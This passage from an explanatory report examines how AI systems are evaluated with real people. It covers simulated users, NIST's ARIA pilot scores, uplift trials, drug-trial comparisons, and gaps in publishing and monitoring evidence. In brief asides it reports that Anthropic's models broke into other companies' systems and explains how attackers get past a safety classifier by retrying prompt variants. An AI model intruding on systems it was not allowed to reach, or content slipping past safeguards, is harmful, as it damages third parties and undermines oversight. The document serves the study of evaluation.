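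Bean and colleagues' trial used models that developers had replaced by the time the results appeared, and a chatbot built for the task might do better. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested one in Google's health app. In 866 conversations with 802 American adults, an agent that followed a structured procedure to prepare people for a medical appointment outperformed a chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions. Patients and clinicians who did not know which system they were judging preferred the agent. This is good evidence that a structured procedure helps, but the trial did not measure patients' health, and because it compared two chatbots, it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

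Patients' and clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated. If both groups rated all 866 conversations, a true correlation of 0.1 would have reached significance about 84% of the time, so the true correlation is probably small, if there is one. A developer who replaces users' ratings with experts' may therefore be measuring something other than what users' ratings measure.

Replacing users with another AI model causes similar problems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop, and another AI model normally plays the customer. They compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely objected to mistakes, so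 the agent was more successful with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and its success rate with people. The gap was 17 percentage points when GPT-5.1 played the customer and about 10 when GPT-4o did. The agent's success rate also differed by about 8 points between separate groups of people, so the best simulators came fairly close to human variation on this measure. However, the human customers were paid volunteers playing a role, and people who have really missed a flight may be less patient.

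In both medicine and biology, a model's score when tested alone was a poor guide to how much it would help people. A developer who relies on that score will probably overestimate how much the model helps a novice make a weapon, and so add safeguards too early. The same mistake with a medical chatbot could lead a developer to release a product that doesn't benefit patients.

### The ARIA pilot

Tests without people can also make an application look safer than it is in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to measure such differences. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explain that a system can perform its intended task very well and still contribute to harm, so NIST needs to measure performance and risk separately.

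*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describes a NIST pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to plan meals, plan a journey, or discuss a television series without revealing its plot. NIST tested them with a fixed set of prompts (model testing), with human red teamers, and by having people use them normally (field testing).

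NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

| | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application got its worst score in a different kind of test. A and B looked safer in model testing than in field testing, but C looked much riskier. A developer therefore can't correct a model test's result by adding a fixed amount to account for real users.

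NIST warns that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful, so the bottom row doesn't show that A is the safest application and C the most dangerous. Each application did a different task. If a score depends on both the application and the task, three scores aren't enough to separate their effects. Application C might have done well on television plots, and A might have failed at meals.

The tasks' fixed prompts also differed in number and difficulty. The television test had three prompts and the meal test had eight, including requests for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease and for a version that was "the more raw, the better". These differences matter more because the overall score in all three columns equals the worst of the three test scores. C's 6.30 comes entirely from its answers to the meal prompts.

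The scores also have no margins of error. Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, and in 111 of 964 risk assessments they could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. Users and annotators sometimes disagreed. In field testing, users rated application B riskier than annotators did (5.00 versus 3.58), but rated application A less risky. *Branching Out* (2025) describes the "measurement tree" that NIST used to combine these kinds of evidence into one number. Readers can use the tree to trace a score back to its parts, but it doesn't make those parts more reliable.

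Even within a column, the gap between tests does not isolate the effect of involving people, because the questions also changed. Bean and colleagues' trial is stronger evidence about that effect because its participants and models worked on the same scenarios. To rank the applications, NIST would have to give them all the same task, assign testers to them at random and report the uncertainty. The pilot was not meant to rank them, and GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme.

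Even a valid ranking might lack construct validity. NIST intends television spoilers to stand in for private or dangerous information, but an application that keeps the end of a series secret might still reveal somebody's address.

### Problems special to trials of AI

Paskov and colleagues invited 53 experts to discuss the difficulties of trials with people, and 16 took part. Only one of them worked for an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence about independent research than about developers' private trials.

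The model may change during the study. A cybersecurity researcher reported that a publicly available model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product rather than of one model. Developers could solve this by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends. Researchers would then depend on the developer's cooperation, and their results would apply to a model that the public may no longer use.

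Control groups are hard to keep away from AI. One expert contrasted this with a drug trial, in which people who don't receive the drug usually can't get it elsewhere. Researchers can block websites, lend participants restricted laptops, keep the groups apart or offer an amnesty to people who admit breaking the rules, but these measures make the study less like ordinary life. Cash prizes for success can make participants try as hard as a real attacker would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

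Even if everyone in the control group follows the rules, the group may be the wrong comparison. Programmers had software that completed their code before they had AI assistants, so the measured benefit of an assistant depends on which older tools the control group is allowed to use. As people come to rely on AI, a group without it becomes less realistic. Comparing each new model with the last one avoids this problem but can hide a gradual increase in danger.

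Researchers should compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with recent models, although this requires an extra group of participants. Trials can miss small increases between successive models even when those increases add up to a large one. Suppose that novices' success rate starts at 20% and each of six successive models raises it by 15% over the one before. The first model raises the rate to 23%, and a trial with 100 people per group would detect that change only about 8% of the time. By the sixth model the rate is 20% × 1.15⁶, or about 46%, and a trial of the same size comparing that model with the starting point would detect the change about 98% of the time.

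Users also get better at using AI. An expert from an AI company expected that complete beginners would gain little from a model at first but might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can test people's skill before the trial, balance the groups by experience or give everyone training. Training takes time and makes participants less like today's beginners. That difference may be an advantage if a regulator wants to know what people will be able to do in a year. Researchers could also randomly assign half the AI group to several weeks of practice and measure the effect.

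Practice cannot show what people will do with a model that does not exist yet. Before a trial starts, researchers can ask experts and decision-makers what each possible result would imply about real harm, which at least prevents the researchers from choosing a convenient interpretation afterwards. The experts also suggested shared libraries of tasks, so that research teams could compare results and split the cost. Paskov and colleagues warn that standard tasks may lead researchers to study what is easy to measure. AI agents can also take the place of participants in a cheap rehearsal, but like the simulated customers, they may behave differently from people.

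### Why results expire

A trial tests a particular model with particular tools and users. Its result may stop applying when any of these changes, even if the trial was run correctly.

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, worked out when data from an old trial can still provide evidence about an updated model. One of their examples is a system that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose the trial compared hospitals without the system to hospitals where it warned doctors whenever a patient's risk score exceeded 0.7.

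If an update raises the threshold to 0.8, the trial has already covered every decision the new version will make. Patients who scored above 0.8 received warnings in the trial, and patients in the control group who scored between 0.7 and 0.8 did not. Researchers can use these patients' outcomes to calculate a minimum benefit for the new version. They have to assume that a warning from a more accurate system helps patients at least as much as the same warning from a less accurate one, and that doctors who receive no warning act as they would without the system.

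If the update instead lowers the threshold to 0.6, patients between 0.6 and 0.7 will receive warnings that no such patient received in the trial. The trial data can't show whether these warnings will save lives or distract doctors. If these patients make up 10% of the total, their survival with a warning could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the highest and lowest possible estimates of overall survival are at least 10 percentage points apart. The new version could be more accurate and still lead to worse outcomes, as in an example from Chen and Oberst.

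The method is less useful for chatbots, because almost every reply from a new model is one that nobody saw in the trial. If every output is new, the trial data provide no useful limits. Sorting replies into categories such as "correct" and "incorrect" would help only if all replies in a category affected users in the same way. That assumption would often fail, because Bean and colleagues' participants struggled to pick out good advice when it was mixed with bad. Chen and Oberst make the more practical recommendation to include at least two models of different accuracy in the original trial. If patients do worse with the more accurate model even when both models give the same output, the researchers know that their main assumption is wrong.

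New tools can change an experiment's result even if the model stays the same. An agent that can order materials or run laboratory software gives a novice different help from a chatbot that only answers questions. People who want to misuse a model also adapt to its safeguards. If a classifier blocks 99% of attack prompts in a test, an attacker who can try 100 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and may share the successful one with others. The 99% figure soon goes out of date because it describes prompts that people wrote before they knew what the classifier would block.

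Evidence of safety usually goes out of date sooner than evidence of danger. A more capable model may help novices who gained nothing from the last one. But if researchers show that a model can help somebody make a weapon, any published copy of its weights will remain dangerous even after the developer releases a safer successor.

Findings about people may stay true longer than findings about models. Whichever model they use, patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms they think are unimportant, and users will keep liking praise. A developer can use a trial of an older model to decide what to test in a new one, but needs new evidence to show that the new model passes those tests.

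### The comparison with drug trials

Bean and colleagues argue that AI systems, like new medicines, need testing with real users before release. Drug developers usually start by giving a medicine to a few dozen people to look for serious side effects and find a safe dose. They then test it on a larger group, often a few hundred patients, for signs that it works. Finally, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. Monitoring continues after approval.

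AI developers can copy this gradual increase in exposure. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) recommends starting with a small pilot, in which researchers watch closely for unexpected failures and change the system as they learn. A pilot can show whether a system is practical to use, but it is usually too small and too loosely planned to show that the system works. For that, the paper recommends a randomized trial with a registered plan, a sample large enough to detect a plausible effect, and an outcome that matters to the participants. It warns against choosing an outcome just because a digital platform already records it. OpenAI made this mistake when it relied on users' ratings of GPT-4o.

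The comparison works best for a product with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that helps patients prepare for appointments. Its developer can specify who will use it and what counts as success, and keep the model unchanged until the trial ends.

The drug-trial approach works less well for a general-purpose model. A drug company seeks approval for particular conditions and doses, whereas people use the same chatbot to write code, discuss a divorce and plan a meal. A developer can't run a large trial for every use, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others. A developer may also update a model several times in the year after a trial, whereas a drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval. There is also no good placebo for a chatbot, because people can see whether they are using a chatbot.

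The largest difference between drug trials and trials of AI models is who gets hurt. Most side effects of a drug fall on the patient, who agreed to take it and may benefit from it. If a model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, the victims are people who never agreed to take part in the trial. A trial can measure a model's benefits and side effects in the people who use it, but it can't ethically measure the harm that criminals would do to everyone else.

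Some apparent differences between drugs and AI matter less. Drugs also face opponents that adapt. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and doctors respond by tracking resistance and changing treatments instead of abandoning trials. AI developers also have some advantages. They can enrol a million users in an A/B test in a day and withdraw a hosted model faster than a drug company can recall pills from people's homes.

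The most useful part of the drug system may be that it divides responsibility between the company and a public regulator. The company normally has to convince the regulator before it can sell a new medicine, and the regulator can examine the data and ask for more. For GPT-2 and GPT-4o, OpenAI designed the tests, interpreted the results and made the release decisions. Independent review would have improved both decisions, even with the same tests, because a reviewer with no stake in the launch could have asked what result would have stopped it.

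### Who holds the evidence

Developers hold most of the evidence about how people use their models. Only OpenAI can compare a replay forecast with ChatGPT's actual failure rates, and only Anthropic could search its 481 million transcripts for harmful actions. Developers also decide what to publish, and outsiders can't tell what they have left out. They do sometimes publish embarrassing results, as Anthropic did when it disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems.

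Independent researchers keep results private too. The Zurich team refused to publish its final analysis or use its data again. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with their interviewees. Researchers had published nine of these and submitted four for review, but did not expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns. Secrecy is sometimes right, since a full account of how novices came closest to growing a virus could help others grow one. But one expert complained that developers' reports often omit basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week.

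Selective publication can make weak evidence look strong. The chatbot in the earlier example raises success from 20% to 30%, an effect that a trial with 100 people per group has about a 37% chance of detecting. Three such trials would all find no effect 25% of the time (0.63³), compared with 86% (0.95³) if the chatbot made no difference. Three negative results therefore favour "no difference" by about 3.4 to 1, as long as the developer ran only three trials. If it kept running trials until it had three negative results and published only those, readers would see the same results whether or not the chatbot raised success, so the results would not be evidence either way.

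Public registration would help with this even when the results must stay secret. A developer could announce each trial in advance, with its sample size, main outcome measure and completion date, and later state whether the trial had finished. Outsiders would then at least know how many results were missing. Paskov and colleagues describe a further step, tiered access, in which trusted reviewers see sensitive details and the public gets a less detailed account. Researchers can also insist on a contract that guarantees their right to publish, though a team that depends on the developer for access to the model may have little leverage to demand one.

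Evidence from after release has more basic gaps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Participants said they lacked trusted methods, agreed performance baselines and reliable answers to check a model's output against. They also complained that much of the relevant information was proprietary and that companies had little incentive to report incidents. The report lists the difficulties practitioners face and does not measure how common each one is, but many of the same complaints appear in the published research it reviews.

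The developer can't get some of the missing information either. A company that sells access to a model may not know how its customers' products use it, and customers may be unable to share their logs because these contain personal data. Logs also can't reliably show what a user intended. A request for the symptoms of a poisoning could come from a worried parent, a novelist or a poisoner. Most users ignore surveys from companies, and unhappy users are more likely to answer.

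The lack of baselines makes it hard to judge whether a safeguard has worked. Companies often compare the rate of a problem before and after a change, and Wilder and Zhou explain how this can mislead. Suppose users report 100, 90 and 80 harmful replies in the three months before a new safeguard, and 75 in the month after it. The company can truthfully announce a fall from an average of 90 to 75. But reports were already falling by ten a month, so without the safeguard the next figure would probably have been about 70. The safeguard may have done nothing, or made things slightly worse. Outsiders can check this only if the company publishes its earlier monthly figures and any changes in the number and kind of users.

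Better incident reporting would not reveal small harms spread over many people. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how a reporting system could record a harm that affects thousands of people but may be impossible to observe in any one of them. For example, nobody would report a slight increase in loneliness as an incident or know that a chatbot had caused it. Detecting it requires comparing large groups of users over months. Developers are best placed to make that comparison, and they could let independent researchers choose the outcomes and publish the results.
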